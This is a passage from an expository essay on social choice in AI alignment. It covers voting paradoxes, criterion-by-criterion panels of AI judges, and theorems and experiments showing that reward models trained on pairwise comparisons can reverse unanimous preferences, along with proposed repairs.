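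Another safe method is the *Copeland rule*, which holds a vote on every pair and ranks options by how many votes they win. Since c wins every vote that d wins, plus the vote between them, it always ranks higher. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many AI developers label each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training a reward model. In an idealised setting, this makes the model rank responses by the Copeland rule. (Whether a real reward model reproduces a majority ranking, a property called pairwise majority consistency, is a matter for the next section, and maximal lotteries, which settle cycles by chance, come up after that.)

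The safer methods need more votes. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 votes in a knockout and 120 if the judges compare every pair. A safeguard that needs fewer votes is to compare the knockout's winner with each eliminated response. This takes at most 15 more votes and reveals any response that all the judges prefer to the winner.

### Voting on each proposal separately

Suppose instead that the neighbours vote on three separate proposals for the garden. Each person's utility is the sum of their numbers below for the proposals that pass, or 0 if none pass.

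| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cara | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Swing | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 of 3 |
| Beehive | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Ana's favourite package is yes-yes-no, Ben's is no-yes-yes and Cara's is yes-no-yes. Majority voting passes all three proposals, but everyone would have been better off with none. Ana ranks yes-yes-yes fifth of the eight possible packages, just below no-no-no. Yes-yes-yes isn't anyone's worst package, since each person wants two of the three proposals.

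The failure occurs because a vote records how many people support a proposal but not how much they care. Each proposal lowers total utility by 1, so a planner who added up utilities would reject them all.

The neighbours' preferences are *separable*, meaning that each person favours or opposes a proposal regardless of what is decided on the other proposals. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (published in 2006), prove that when preferences are separable, a voting rule guarantees an efficient package exactly when the package it selects is always some voter's favourite. Such a package is efficient because any other would be worse for that voter. If the package is nobody's favourite, every voter dislikes at least one of the decisions. That decision might matter more to them than all the others together, in which case everyone would prefer the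 package that reverses every decision.

A rule that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately therefore cannot guarantee efficiency when there are three or more proposals or an even number of voters. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only such rule that guarantees efficiency. It does so because any two majorities share at least one voter, who gets their favourite package. Three majorities may have no voter in common, as in the neighbours example.

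Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, a draft of an article published in 2010, study elections that fill several seats, which include votes on proposals as a special case. With at least three seats, or two seats and at least three candidates for one of them, the only seat-by-seat rule that is always efficient is a dictatorship, so giving some voters more power doesn't guarantee efficiency unless one of them has all of it. In one example with two seats and three candidates for each, every voter ranks the elected pair seventh out of nine, while another pair is in everyone's top four.

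### Preferences that make separate votes safe

The problem disappears if voters care equally about every proposal and rank packages by how many of the decisions they disagree with. Majority voting then minimises the total number of disagreements, so no other package can be better for everyone. This is also impossible when some proposals matter more than others, provided that voters agree on how much each one matters. The neighbours don't agree, because each cares most about a different proposal.

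Benoît and Kornhauser describe a condition under which plurality voting for each seat is efficient, even when seats have several candidates. Voters must agree on the order of importance of the seats, and getting a favourite candidate into one seat must outweigh anything that happens in less important seats. Plurality voting is then efficient because, on the most important seat where the elected group differs from any alternative, the elected candidate was some voter's favourite, and that voter prefers the elected group. Benoît and Kornhauser consider this a very strong assumption. They also show that if some group of candidates would beat every other group in a majority vote, majority voting seat by seat will elect it. Under a mild technical condition, Cuhadaroglu and Laine (2012) identify the largest class of separable preferences for which majority voting on each issue is always efficient.

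A group can also check its result without knowing how strongly anyone feels. If at least one voter was on the winning side every time, the package is that voter's favourite and therefore efficient. Such a voter always exists if the winning share of the vote on each of K proposals is above 1 − 1/K, since less than 1/K of the group then loses each vote and at least one voter never loses. If nobody won every vote, the members can hold a final vote between the package and some alternatives, such as rejecting everything.

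Benoît and Kornhauser point out that elections with thousands of voters rarely produce a strictly inefficient result, because almost every outcome is somebody's favourite. This reasoning does not apply to a small panel, since three people voting on ten yes-or-no proposals have at most three favourites among the 1,024 possible packages.

A weaker failure, *Anscombe's paradox*, occurs when most but not necessarily all voters prefer the exact opposite of the package that won issue by issue. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that, when issues count equally, the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote, or if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. With equal weights, all voters can never prefer the opposite package, because under majority voting the average voter agrees with more than half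 of the decisions.

### Verdicts that depend on several findings

Courts and committees often reach a conclusion by settling several premises first. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law allows damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm.

| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
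|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the judges vote on each premise, all three premises pass and the defendant must pay, although every judge thinks the defendant owes nothing. With only two premises, voting this way could still produce a conclusion that most judges reject, which is the better-known *doctrinal paradox*. It could not produce one that they all reject, because any two majorities share at least one judge, and that judge accepts both premises.

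Nehring and colleagues generalise this point to any series of linked yes-or-no votes. A series can overrule a unanimous judgement exactly when three or more decisions can together force another one, but no smaller group of them would. Suppose the neighbours must hire two of five gardeners. Ana wants gardeners 1 and 5, Ben wants 2 and 5, and Cara wants 3 and 5. They vote on gardeners 1, 2 and 3 in turn and reject each by two votes to one. Only 4 and 5 remain, so they have to hire gardener 4, whom nobody wanted.

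Changing the order of the votes sometimes helps. A group that is ranking options never overrules a unanimous preference if it settles every pair involving one option, then every remaining pair involving another, and so on, with earlier decisions taking priority. But no order guarantees that unanimous views are respected when a group hires two gardeners out of five, or when a verdict requires three or more premises. Suppose the judges vote on damages first. All of them accept causation, but the first judge rejects duty, the second rejects negligence, and the third accepts everything. They deny damages by two votes to one, then accept duty and negligence by the same margin. To be consistent, the court must now reject causation, which every judge accepts.

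Raising the number of votes needed for each premise works in simple cases. If a verdict requires all K premises, Nehring shows that each must win more than a 1 − 1/K share of the vote. At least one judge then accepts all the premises that pass. With three premises, a court of three must be unanimous on each one, and a court of five needs four votes. However, the court may then reject a case that most judges would accept. If three of five judges accept all the premises and the other two reject causation, causation fails because it is one vote short.

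No thresholds work for a rule that requires, say, at least two of four criteria. The four thresholds must average at least one half to ensure that the group never accepts what every judge rejects, but at most one third to ensure that it never rejects what every judge accepts. Nehring proves that if the group decides each criterion separately, and the rule requires at least L of K criteria, where K is at least 4 and L is strictly between 1 and K, the only method that never contradicts a unanimous verdict is to let one person decide every criterion.

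Nehring thinks that a group should follow its members' unanimous view when the decision affects their own interests, but that the case for doing so is weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. The distinction is persuasive for courts, because a judge loses nothing personally when the court awards damages, and the parties are entitled to a verdict that follows from the court's stated findings. The neighbours, however, have to live with the pond, and consistent reasons do little to make up for a garden that none of them wanted.

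### Panels of AI judges

Developers sometimes have several language models grade a response against a list of criteria, or check an action against the clauses of a written policy. If the system approves whatever wins a majority vote on every criterion, it can approve a response that every model would reject.

It is uncertain how often this happens. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether even the ordinary paradox is a significant concern in practice. But the risk grows with the number of criteria. Suppose three judges each pass a response on each criterion with probability 0.8, independently of one another. With three criteria, the panel approves 1.3% of responses even though all three judges would fail them. With ten, the panel approves 33% of responses, nearly half of which (15% of all responses) all three judges would fail. A panel that took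 a majority of the judges' overall verdicts would approve only 3.2%. Real judges tend to object to the same criteria, which would make reversals rarer.

Averaging scores avoids the problem when each judge's verdict depends on a weighted total and all the judges use the same weights. The panel's total then equals the average of the judges' totals, so if every judge's total is below the pass mark, the panel's is too. The problem can return if the judges use different weights and the system averages weights and scores separately. Suppose one judge weights accuracy 0.9 and clarity 0.1, and scores a response 2 for accuracy and 10 for clarity. A second judge reverses both the weights and the scores. Each judge's total is 2.8, but the average weights are both 0.5 and the average scores are both 6, so the panel's total is 6. With a pass mark of 5, the response passes although both judges fail it.

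When judges are estimating facts, a reversal can be correct. Suppose each judge in the court example is right about each premise 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand. A premise that wins two votes to one is then true with probability 0.9, so all three are true with probability 0.73, and the panel's verdict is probably right even though all three judges reject it. If the judges are right only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.34, and their shared verdict is more likely to be right. Nehring notes that superior information cannot justify the reversal if the judges already know one another's opinions, but AI judges often work separately.

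However, language models' errors are far from independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested majority votes by panels of three small language models on closed-ended tasks. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges share most of their errors. These panels voted on one overall verdict rather than on separate criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how often voting by criterion reverses a shared verdict. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures this. Developers who already collect each judge's marks on every criterion could measure it with little extra work by using those marks to work out each judge's own verdict and comparing it with the panel's.

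## How a trained reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

The panels in the previous section judged responses as they arrived. Most developers instead collect comparisons in advance and fit a reward model to them, which gives each response a single score meant to reflect the preferences of everyone who made the comparisons. If all of those people preferred response y to response x, y should get the higher score. Whether it does depends on how freely training can set the scores.

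### Fitting scores to comparisons

Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard method, which assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that annotators' choices are noisy signs of it. If one response is g points stronger than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that an annotator will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3.

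Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + e^d), summed over all comparisons, where d is the score of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Widening a lead that is already large therefore reduces the loss very little, but a large lead adds a lot to the loss whenever an annotator prefers the lower-scoring response.

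Suppose two of three annotators prefer y to x. The loss for this pair then has terms favoring each response, and it is lowest when y's reward exceeds x's by ln 2 (about 0.69), the gap at which the model predicts a two-thirds chance that an annotator prefers y. If all three prefer y, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

The Bradley-Terry model suits judges who make random errors about a shared truth. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that people with different values are not making errors, and that fitting one score to their comparisons amounts to a voting method. They therefore test this method against two standards for voting methods. *Pareto optimality* (PO) is the weak Pareto principle applied to the reward's ranking. *Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the reward to reproduce the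 ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, when such a ranking exists and the reward model can produce it.

Some developers write a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language", and have a person or a model compare responses under each one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter, and a principle that counts double as two voters with the same ranking. If PO fails, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy think PO matters more here than with human raters, because a few principles will often all agree, while a large group of people rarely will.

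### With free scores, the fit ranks as the Borda count does

Suppose first that training can give each response any score, regardless of the scores of the others. Five annotators compare three responses, P, Q and R. Three rank them P, Q, R from best to worst, and the other two rank them Q, R, P. A response's *Borda count* is the total number of comparisons it wins across all annotators and opponents.

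| Response | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | | 5 | 7 | 0.31 |
| R | 2 | 0 | | 2 | −1.24 |

(Only the gaps between scores matter, so P's score can be fixed at 0.)

The scores fall in the same order as the Borda counts, and this always happens when a best fit with finite scores exists. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

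1. At the best fit, a small change to one response's score leaves the total loss unchanged. Working out the derivative shows that this holds only if the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. In the table, the model predicts that Q beats P 57.6% of the time and R 82.4% of the time. The actual figures are 40% and 100%, and both pairs average 70%.
2. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same set of opponents. (The proof counts each response as tying with itself, so that all of them face the same set.)
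3. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual win rates, which is the Borda order.

The equality in the first step goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on rating players. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces their theorem.

The Borda count preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers y to x, then anyone who prefers x to some third response also prefers y to it. So y wins at least as many comparisons as x against every other response, and it wins every comparison with x. Its count, and therefore its score, must be higher than x's. This is true even if the developer samples some opponents more often than others, because y does at least as well as x against each one. The sampling can, however, change how the fit ranks pairs on which people disagree. In the table, all five annotators prefer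 Q to R, and the fit scores Q above R.

The fit violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC) even when each option's score can take any value. A three-to-two majority prefers P to Q, and the ranking P, Q, R agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fit puts Q first because Q has broader support.

### When scores must be linear

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't store a separate score for each. Instead, it computes scores from a response's *features*, which are numbers that describe the response. Halpern and colleagues explain that one way to build such a model is to remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, freeze the rest, and train only a set of weights on the features it produces. The score is then a linear reward, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

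Ge and colleagues call their version of this setting *linear social choice*. Each response has a known list of features. Each voter has their own weights, which the developer doesn't know, and ranks the responses by the weighted sum of their features. The developer sees every voter's complete ranking and must choose one set of weights for the reward.

Linearity rules out many rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) describe three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight puts the middle response first or last, so only two of the six rankings are available.

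The restriction does no harm with two features and three responses that don't lie on a line, because the weights can be chosen to produce any gaps between the scores. The Borda argument then applies, and the fit keeps every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit can fail to do so with four responses.

Ge and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 3.1. Take any rule that chooses linear weights by minimising a loss summed over all voters and all pairs, where the loss depends on the score of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one. The rule fails both PO and PMC if the loss meets two conditions:

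- It is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the difference grows. It must also be either strictly convex or nondecreasing.
- It can go below its value at a difference of zero. Without this condition, setting all the weights to zero would be a best fit, and every ranking would count as consistent with the result.

The Bradley-Terry, exponential and hinge losses all satisfy both conditions. (The hinge loss is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin.) A rule "fails" if it produces a reversal for at least one set of responses and voters.

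### Six responses and three voters

The proof uses three responses with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Each response has a near-copy whose first feature is lower by a small amount ε. The copies a′ and b′ have the same second feature as their originals, but the second feature of c′ is higher than that of c by δε, where δ is a fraction.

Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.5. Two voters each have weights (1, 3), so they care more about the second feature, and a third has weights (−1, 0). Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over their 45 comparisons gives reward weights of about (0.42, 0.09).

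| Response | Features | Score for the two voters | Score for the third voter | Borda count | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 10 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 8 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 7 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 7 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three voters prefer c′ to c, but the reward ranks c higher. If the scores were unconstrained, c′ would have been well ahead of c and tied with b′. The example also violates PMC, because two of the three voters share a ranking and the reward does not reproduce it, even though their own weights would.

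The reversal comes about as follows:

1. Start with a, b and c alone. Any scores are possible for these three, and the best fit spaces them evenly, with a leading b by 0.47 and b leading c by 0.47. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, its weight must be 0.47. That already accounts for b's whole lead over c, so the second feature gets a weight of 0.
2. Add an exact copy of each response. The loss becomes four times what it was, plus a constant for each response's comparison with its own copy, so the best weights stay the same.
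3. Move the copies slightly to the left, and c′ slightly up as well. If the moves are small enough, the best weights hardly change. Under weights close to (0.47, 0), a move to the left lowers the score, so c′ drops below c.
4. The voters disagree with this change in score. The third voter likes moves to the left. The other two dislike them, but care so much about the second feature that the small upward move is worth more to them.

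For other convex losses, the second weight in step 1 may not be zero. Ge and colleagues show that the voters can always be divided into two groups so that the first weight is positive and the second stays below a fixed limit. A small enough δ then makes the leftward move outweigh the upward one.

### A correction to the printed proof

The published proof gives the larger group of voters weights of (1, 1), which don't produce the ranking it needs. With these weights, c′ scores −ε + δε, which is negative because δ is less than 1. These voters therefore rank c above c′, so the preference between the two is no longer unanimous. A footnote in the proof gives this score with the opposite sign.

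Giving this group weights of (1, t), where t is greater than 1/δ, repairs the proof. Then c′ scores (tδ − 1)ε, which is positive, and the other comparisons have the same results as before. The table above uses t = 3, which exceeds 1/0.5. The rest of the proof can stay as it is because the loss depends only on the voters' rankings, and the new weights produce the rankings that Ge and colleagues intended. Nasipuri and colleagues also note, without going into detail, that the proof contains a correctable error in a weight vector.

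Hollender and Kraiczy's summary of the construction also uses (1, 1) but does not fix the position of c′. For the Bradley-Terry loss, one could keep (1, 1) and put c′ at (−ε, 2ε) instead. Both groups then prefer c′ to c, but the best weights still rank c′ below c because they are close to (0.47, 0).

### Disagreement limits the size of the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy use a one-voter example to explain why the fit gets an easy comparison wrong. The options are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's weights are (0.5, 1). The voter scores a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and so ranks them a, c, b. The reward's weights must have length 1, so training can choose their direction but not their size.

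The best weights are about (0.998, 0.055). With these weights, a scores 0.998, b scores 0 and c scores −0.094, so b ranks above c even though the voter prefers c to b.

| Weights | Loss on the pairs that include a | Loss on c against b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, (0.998, 0.055) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| Voter's own direction, (0.447, 0.894) | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.68 |

Turning the weights towards the voter's direction would correct the small comparison and reduce its loss by 0.07. It would also shrink a's lead over b and c, which would add 0.41 to the loss. Without the limit on length, this conflict would disappear, because training could keep the voter's direction and make the weights longer. That would widen every correct lead and bring the total loss as close to zero as we like. Weights that reverse any pair can't bring the loss that low, because a reversed pair always has a loss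 of at least 0.69.

The six-response example sets no explicit limit on the weights, but the voters' disagreements have the same effect. When voters split two to one on a pair, a lead of 0.69 minimizes the loss for that pair, and any larger lead raises it. Voters split this way on fourteen of the fifteen pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the differences between disputed responses span the whole feature space, very long weight vectors always produce a high loss. This limits the length of the weight vector, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse.

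The comparisons compete unevenly to set the model's weights. Each one pushes the weights along the difference between its two responses' features, with a strength equal to the length of that difference times the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. The difference between a and c is 20 times as long as the one between c′ and c. The long comparison also has three near-duplicates, because a and a′ are each compared with both c and c′. The short comparison between c′ and c therefore has little influence, although it is the only one on which everybody agrees. Halpern and colleagues describe the same conflict as one between ordering each pair correctly and giving it a wide margin, when the same weights must do both for every pair.

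The outcome also fits the pattern of the earlier sections, because a linear reward is in effect a weighted sum of the voters' utilities. It increases with every feature change that all voters like exactly when its weights are a sum of the voters' own weights, each multiplied by a nonnegative number, with at least one of those numbers positive. In the six-response example, the trained weights (0.42, 0.09) equal about 0.03 × (1, 3) − 0.39 × (−1, 0). Training has in effect given the third voter a negative weight, and a negative weight on any voter makes it possible for the reward to go against a unanimous preference.

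Suitable linear rewards do exist here. Doubling the majority's weights and adding the third voter's gives (1, 6), which scores c′ at 0.2 and c at 0. The restriction to linear scores therefore doesn't force the reversal in this example. It arises because the loss measures how well the weights predict all the comparisons together, and a better overall prediction is available at the cost of the unanimous pair. (A developer can't simply add up the voters' weights, because the comparisons don't reveal them directly.)

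### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing linear scores with either of two natural, more flexible extensions doesn't solve the problem. Their theorems cover losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, which include the Bradley-Terry loss but not the hinge loss. The problem can arise with only three voters, all of them still linear.

The first extension allows the reward to be a polynomial in the features, up to some fixed degree. For every such degree, there are responses with only two features for which the best-fitting polynomial fails both PO and PMC.

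In the construction, two voters care only about the first feature and the third cares only about the second. One response lies at the origin, and a near-copy of it has slightly more of both features, so all three voters prefer the copy. The remaining responses lie on parallel lines, along which the second feature falls by two units for each unit the first rises. Hollender and Kraiczy place them so that, when the copy coincides with the original, the formula "minus the first feature, minus the second" gives exactly the scores that an unrestricted fit would choose. There are enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree gives these scores. When the copy moves slightly away from the original, the best polynomial stays close to that formula, so it scores the copy lower because the copy has more of both features.

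The formula does well on the other responses because every gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. A reward that penalises both features therefore still rises in the direction the majority prefers. The formula is wrong only on the pair in which both features improve at once.

The second extension is a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is then a surface of flat pieces, and the number of units limits the number of pieces. Hollender and Kraiczy place so many responses on each piece of a chosen surface that any equally good network must match that surface around the critical pair. They prove that for every fixed width of two or more units, the best fit can fail PO under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The theorem doesn't cover every such limit or networks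 without one, and it doesn't address PMC.

| Reward model | Responses used in the proof |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 8 |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 112 |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 27 |
| Network with 100 hidden units | about 1.5 million |

Smaller examples may exist, but the trend in the table is informative. The theorems fix the model first and then find responses for which it reverses a unanimous preference. If a developer fixes the responses first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each of them any score, and the Borda argument applies again. A model that is flexible enough for a given set of comparisons therefore preserves the unanimous preferences within it. This protection covers only those responses, and a model that can give every training response an arbitrary score may generalise poorly to new ones.

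### Linear rules that see only majorities

Ge and colleagues show that labelling each pair with the majority's choice before training, as many developers do, restores PMC for linear rewards under mild conditions on the loss. If a linear reward can produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, then any linear reward whose loss is close enough to the minimum produces that ranking.

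It does not restore PO. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote fails PO, whether or not the rule minimises a loss. Their example has five voters and nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth, m, has a value of 1/5 for every feature and beats each of the others in a majority vote.

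No linear reward can put m first. The score of m is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most 4/5 of the largest weight in absolute value. One of the other eight responses always scores that full absolute value, so the rule must place some response above m. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five rankings that gives the same majority results but in which every voter prefers m to that response. A rule that uses only majority results gives the same output for all eight sets, so whichever response it places above m, it overrules a unanimous preference in one of them.

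The Copeland rule avoids this problem when the rankings are unrestricted. Methods that use more than majority results can also violate PO when they must output a ranking that a linear reward can produce. The Kemeny rule, for example, picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, and Ge and colleagues find that it no longer satisfies PO under this restriction.

### How far these results reach

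The theorems show that the usual training method does not guarantee that a reward model will preserve a unanimous preference. They do not show how often reversals occur, because each proof uses responses and voters chosen to produce one. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and as a framework for comparing methods. The next section covers measured rates and possible repairs.

All the loss-based proofs reverse a pair of nearly identical responses, but reversals can also occur between responses that are further apart. In the six-response example, with δ still at 0.5, the reversal persists when the copies lie 0.4 to the left of their originals, which is a large distance when a and b are only 1 apart. It has disappeared by a distance of 0.5. Even a small difference in features may matter to people. The linear model represents how each voter ranks the responses but not how strongly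 they feel, so it can't measure how much anyone loses when c replaces c′.

The effect on the final language model depends on the penalty for departing from the starting model. In the example, the reward for c is about 0.04 higher than for c′. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of c against c′ by e^(0.38), or about 1.5. With a weight of 0.01, it multiplies them by about 44. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation can turn a minor error in the reward into a large shift in behaviour.

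The assumption of fixed features is harder to justify. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case, because many developers train the features together with the final weights. Training could then move c and c′ apart, which fixed features don't allow. However, having many features offers less protection than it seems to. A model with 4,096 features can give arbitrary scores to as many as 4,097 responses, as long as their features are not specially related, but Nasipuri and colleagues observe that in practice there are far more responses than features.

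The theorems also describe the exact minimum of the loss, but real training usually stops before reaching it. Developers often add a penalty on large weights as well. The penalty is unlikely to help with these reversals because it is an explicit budget, and the one-voter example shows that a budget can cause a reversal even without disagreement.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their result extends to the networks developers use as reward models. They expect it to hold for networks of any fixed depth and width on top of frozen features, and then for transformers (the architecture behind current language models) of any fixed size, given similar losses and suitable limits on the parameters. Even if someone proves this, the set of responses needed to cause a reversal in a large transformer could be far bigger than any dataset people will ever label.

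## Measuring and preventing reversals in reward models

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear reward models reverse unanimous preferences. They used data that Google DeepMind had collected for its Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups debating a question. The data contain 2,710 elections, each with five people ranking four AI-written statements. Each trial sampled 500 elections, and a pretrained text encoder converted each question-statement pair into 768 features.

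A linear reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the other pairs that had a majority winner. The best alternative, a linear program described below, reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. A trial therefore had at most about 760 unanimous pairs, of which the Bradley-Terry reward reversed about 17 and the linear program about 3.

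### The test pairs were also the training pairs

These rates count errors on the same comparisons that each method trained on, and Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out elections. The rates show how well a method reproduces rankings it has already seen, whereas a deployed reward model mostly scores new responses. Fitting the training data is also easy here because the four statements in an election differ in at most three independent directions, so 768 weights had to satisfy about 1,500 independent constraints.

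The fit was much worse when the researchers compressed the features. The table gives the percentage of pairs reversed in some of their runs.

| Features | Elections | Unanimous pairs: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs: linear program | Other majority pairs: Bradley-Terry | Other majority pairs: linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 14.93 | 13.69 | 36.53 | 32.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.70 | 5.91 | 29.03 | 17.26 |
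| 150 | 500 | 8.34 | 9.26 | 31.40 | 28.17 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34 | 5.07 | 26.35 | 16.12 |
| 768 | 500 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 22.71 | 1.72 |

In all eight compressed runs, the linear program reversed fewer of the non-unanimous majority pairs than the Bradley-Terry reward did. The Bradley-Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous pairs in five of the eight, including every run with 100 or more features, although at 100 features the difference was much smaller than the variation between trials. The evidence that the linear program protects unanimous preferences therefore comes mainly from the run with all 768 features, where it could nearly memorise the rankings.

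The comparison also puts the Bradley-Terry reward at a disadvantage. The researchers limited each of its weights to between −1 and 1, a kind of explicit budget that can cause reversals by itself, and stopped their solver after at most 100 steps. On the majority pairs, the linear program had the further advantage of training directly on the majority winners, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward was trained to predict vote shares.

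Nasipuri and colleagues also ran simulations, again counting reversals on the training pairs. They drew a reference ranking from a random linear reward and gave each voter a randomly altered copy of it. With 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the linear program had the lowest reversal rates at every level of alteration. The Bradley-Terry reward's rates were much higher, and the gap grew as the voters' rankings moved further from the reference. The paper plots these results but gives no exact figures. With six responses and five features, the linear program produced no reversals, as expected with so few responses for the number of features.

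### Choosing the ranking first

Ge and colleagues designed a rule, *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*, that determines the ranking before finding weights. It needs the features of each response, a list of the unanimous pairs, and each response's Copeland score (its number of majority wins).

1. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether any weights would rank it first while keeping every unanimous pair in the right order. If none would, try the response with the next highest score.
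2. Fix the successful response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.
3. Return weights that produce the finished ranking.

Each check is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It searches for weights that score the required winner of each pair at least one point above the loser.

In the six-response example, the majority's own weights produce the majority's ranking, so the rule returns that ranking and places c′ above c.

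The rule satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) because its first step rejects any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Ge and colleagues further prove that a response most voters put first comes first, and that a response in first place stays there if a voter moves it up.

These guarantees assume that each voter's ranking could come from some linear reward. Any single voter's ranking keeps every unanimous pair in order, so under this assumption at least one linear reward does too. Real rankings may not meet the assumption, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing if no weights keep all the unanimous pairs in order.

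The rule can also be slow, because the number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 2,000 responses could take about two million linear programs. But voters don't have to supply complete rankings, because the developer needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority winners, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating by sampling.

Satisfying PMC also has a drawback. Suppose 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that if PMC must hold for every possible comparison, the reward has to follow the first group completely, then switch to the second as soon as two percentage points of voters change sides. A developer may prefer a compromise between the groups. RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but the rule's weights reflect only an order, so the size of a gap doesn't show how many people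 prefer one response to the other.

### A separate correction for each response

The linear program that Nasipuri and colleagues tested works for any rankings, including ones that no linear reward can produce. Each response's score is the weighted sum of its features plus a *slack*, a correction for that response alone.

In the earlier example, three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. Suppose everyone ranks the middle response first, the third second and the first last. With a weight of 1, the linear scores are 0, 1 and 2. Adding a slack of 1.001 to the middle response raises its score to 2.001 and puts it first.

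The basic version has three steps:

1. Record the majority winner of every pair that voters compared.
2. If the majorities run in a cycle, order the responses by how many majority votes they lose, with the fewest first, and discard any majority result that contradicts this order. This never discards a unanimous pair, because a response that everyone prefers to another loses fewer votes.
3. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, and the slacks that put every remaining winner ahead by a small fixed margin while keeping the total size of the slacks as low as possible.

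The score that includes the slacks then satisfies PO and PMC, with no assumptions about the voters. But a new response has no slack, so the developer can deploy only the linear part. In the example, the linear part scores the middle response 1 and the third response 2, which reverses the voters' unanimous preference for the middle response.

Minimising the slacks can even make the linear part worse. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four responses, whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With a margin of 1, a slightly negative weight gives the smallest total slack, about 3.03, but reverses four of the six pairs. A positive weight reverses only two but raises the total slack to about 4.95.

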